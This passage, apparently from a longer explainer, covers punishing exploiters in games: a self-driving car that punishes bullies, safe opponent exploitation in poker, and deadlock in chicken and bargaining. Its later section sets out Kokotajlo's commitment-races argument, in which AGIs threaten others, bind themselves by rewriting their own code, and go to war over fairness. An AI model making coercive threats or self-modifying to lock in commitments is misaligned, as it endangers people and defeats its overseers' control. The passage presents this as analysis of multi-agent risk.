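Cooper and colleagues applied the idea to self-driving cars, which back off to avoid a crash, so other drivers can bully them. In an online game, a person and a simulated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car nearer the bridge had the right of way. People earned 13 cents per crossing, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

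In the control group, the car always backed off if a person drove onto the bridge out of turn. In the other group, it also backed off, but punished the person in the next round by taking the bridge first and driving slowly enough that they earned only 2 cents. It then returned to normal if they respected the right of way. In the simplified game used to compute the policy, a person earned about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by crossing second, so bullying gained them about 2 cents and the punishment cost them at least 8.

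About 15% of people in each group never bullied the car. Of those who did, all 16 in the control group bullied it again, compared with 17 of 31 in the group that faced punishment (p = 0.0016). One participant wrote that the car "went agonizingly slow" in the round after the participant bullied it. The car also honked when a person bullied it and throughout the punishment round. The experiment did not separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay.

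Stackelberg punishment makes it unprofitable to exploit a responder's best responses, such as the car backing off when someone is already on the bridge. The cap also leaves room for safety limits, because it lets a designer choose a milder punishment than the harshest one. The harshest punishment would have blocked the bridge indefinitely, and in other driving games it might involve a deliberate crash.

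### Risking only what has been won

In safe exploitation, "exploitation" has its other sense of profiting from a weak opponent. Like a restricted Nash response, it aims to do this in a zero-sum game without heavy losses if the model of that opponent is wrong. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling proposed limiting how far a policy could fall below the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini (2023) point out in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that the guarantee for McCracken and Bowling's algorithm holds only in an endless game.

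In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) found methods for safely exploiting opponents in finite games, something they had earlier conjectured was impossible. One method keeps a running total of "gifts", the expected winnings above the value of the game that the opponent's mistakes have given it. It plays an equilibrium policy until the total is large enough to cover the worst-case loss from playing a best response to its model of the opponent, and then it plays that best response.

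For example, suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors faces an opponent who has a fourth move, a fumble, which always loses. The player starts with an equal mix of the usual three moves. If the opponent fumbles, the total rises from 0 to 1, which is enough for the player to risk showing paper with certainty for one round. If the opponent then shows scissors, the total returns to 0 and the player goes back to the equal mix. If the opponent shows rock, the total rises to 2. A lucky win with the equal mix adds nothing, because the method counts the policy's average payoff against the opponent's move.

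In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays each move a third of the time breaks even against every move, so its opponent cannot give it a gift. The method would therefore never exploit a player who plays rock 40% of the time. To profit from that player, an agent has to risk a loss that earlier gifts do not cover.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* describes an agent that accepts such a risk but limits its expected loss per hand. The agent counts the opponent's actions and treats a bias as real only when the counts are clear evidence of a departure from equilibrium play. It then models the opponent using the smallest bias consistent with that evidence and computes restricted Nash responses to the model. Before using a response, the agent calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if that amount exceeds the limit. A wrong model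 can therefore reduce the agent's profit but cannot raise its worst-case loss above the limit. In Leduc poker, the agent's policy had an exploitability of 0.15, compared with 2.04 for a simpler method that used the same estimates but mixed an ordinary best response into its play.

The exact check requires a game small enough to search completely. Many programs for larger games start from only an approximate equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini adapt the gift method to this case by replacing the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting policy. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) also applies a fixed floor to moves an agent makes only to learn about its opponent.

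None of these methods would stop a leader in chicken or the prisoner's dilemma, which takes only gains above the guaranteed minimum.

### When neither side gives way

Refusal works only if the other side eventually yields, and two players who refuse can do worse than two who give in. When two Bullies meet in chicken, both go straight and each gets 1, less than either could have got by yielding. In Powers and Shoham's tournament, the two versions of Bully finished near last in games against copies of themselves.

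The incentive to refuse first can still be strong. Suppose some drivers commit to going straight before they know whom they will meet, while the others yield. A committed driver gets 3.5 against a driver who yields and 1 against another committed driver. A driver who yields gets 3 against another who yields and 1.5 against a committed driver. Committing therefore gives a higher average payoff as long as fewer than half of the other drivers have committed. If half of them commit, everyone averages 2.25, compared with 3 if everyone yields, and both drivers go straight in a quarter of meetings.

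Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap if they are "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls such agents "bullies" because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats. Whoever commits first can therefore control the others, which gives each agent a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. Who is first depends on what agents know when they commit, so an agent that avoids learning about another's commitment may still be able to move first.

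In his example, two artificial general intelligences (AGIs) each commit to punishing bullies, but their ideas of a fair bargain differ slightly. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war. Suppose they have ten coins to divide, and the first can use no more than five. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each of them five. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets 3.33 and the second 6.67. If each insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 11.67 coins and they can't reach a deal.

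Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may fail to foresee this and make wiser commitments, because the pressure to commit early may affect them before they are wise enough. He also argues that brutal threats and damaging fights could be more common among AGIs, even if they are rare among people, because an AGI could bind itself by changing its own code and might have less to fear from retaliation. He is not certain that the problem is a big one.

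Refusing only some of the time partly solves the problem. If the first agent thinks five each is fair, it can accept the demand for 6.67 with a probability just under 75%. The second agent then gains nothing by demanding more than five, and if it does so anyway, the pair loses about a quarter of the coins on average, not all of them. The smaller the disagreement about fairness, the fewer coins they lose. But this deters only an agent that responds to the first agent's rule. The second agent could have made a similar commitment to punish anyone who refuses what it considers fair, and then it is again unclear which agent should adapt to the other.

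The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a more absolute defence in 1984. He argued that if everyone's dispositions are visible, it is better to become someone who always ignores threats, because nobody gains by threatening such a person. But this defence can fail if the threatener makes a mistake. In Parfit's example, a castaway who always carries out his threats forgets that his companion now ignores them, threatens to blow up their island unless he gets a coconut, and kills them both.

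Another approach is to make deadlock less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* considers two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and fear a war if both insist on taking it. Each country sends a representative to play the game on its behalf. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves neither country worse off than under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played. For example, the representatives might bargain exactly as before, but with a less destructive outcome if both insist. Finding such a change can be computationally hard, and the countries still have to decide who gets the desert.
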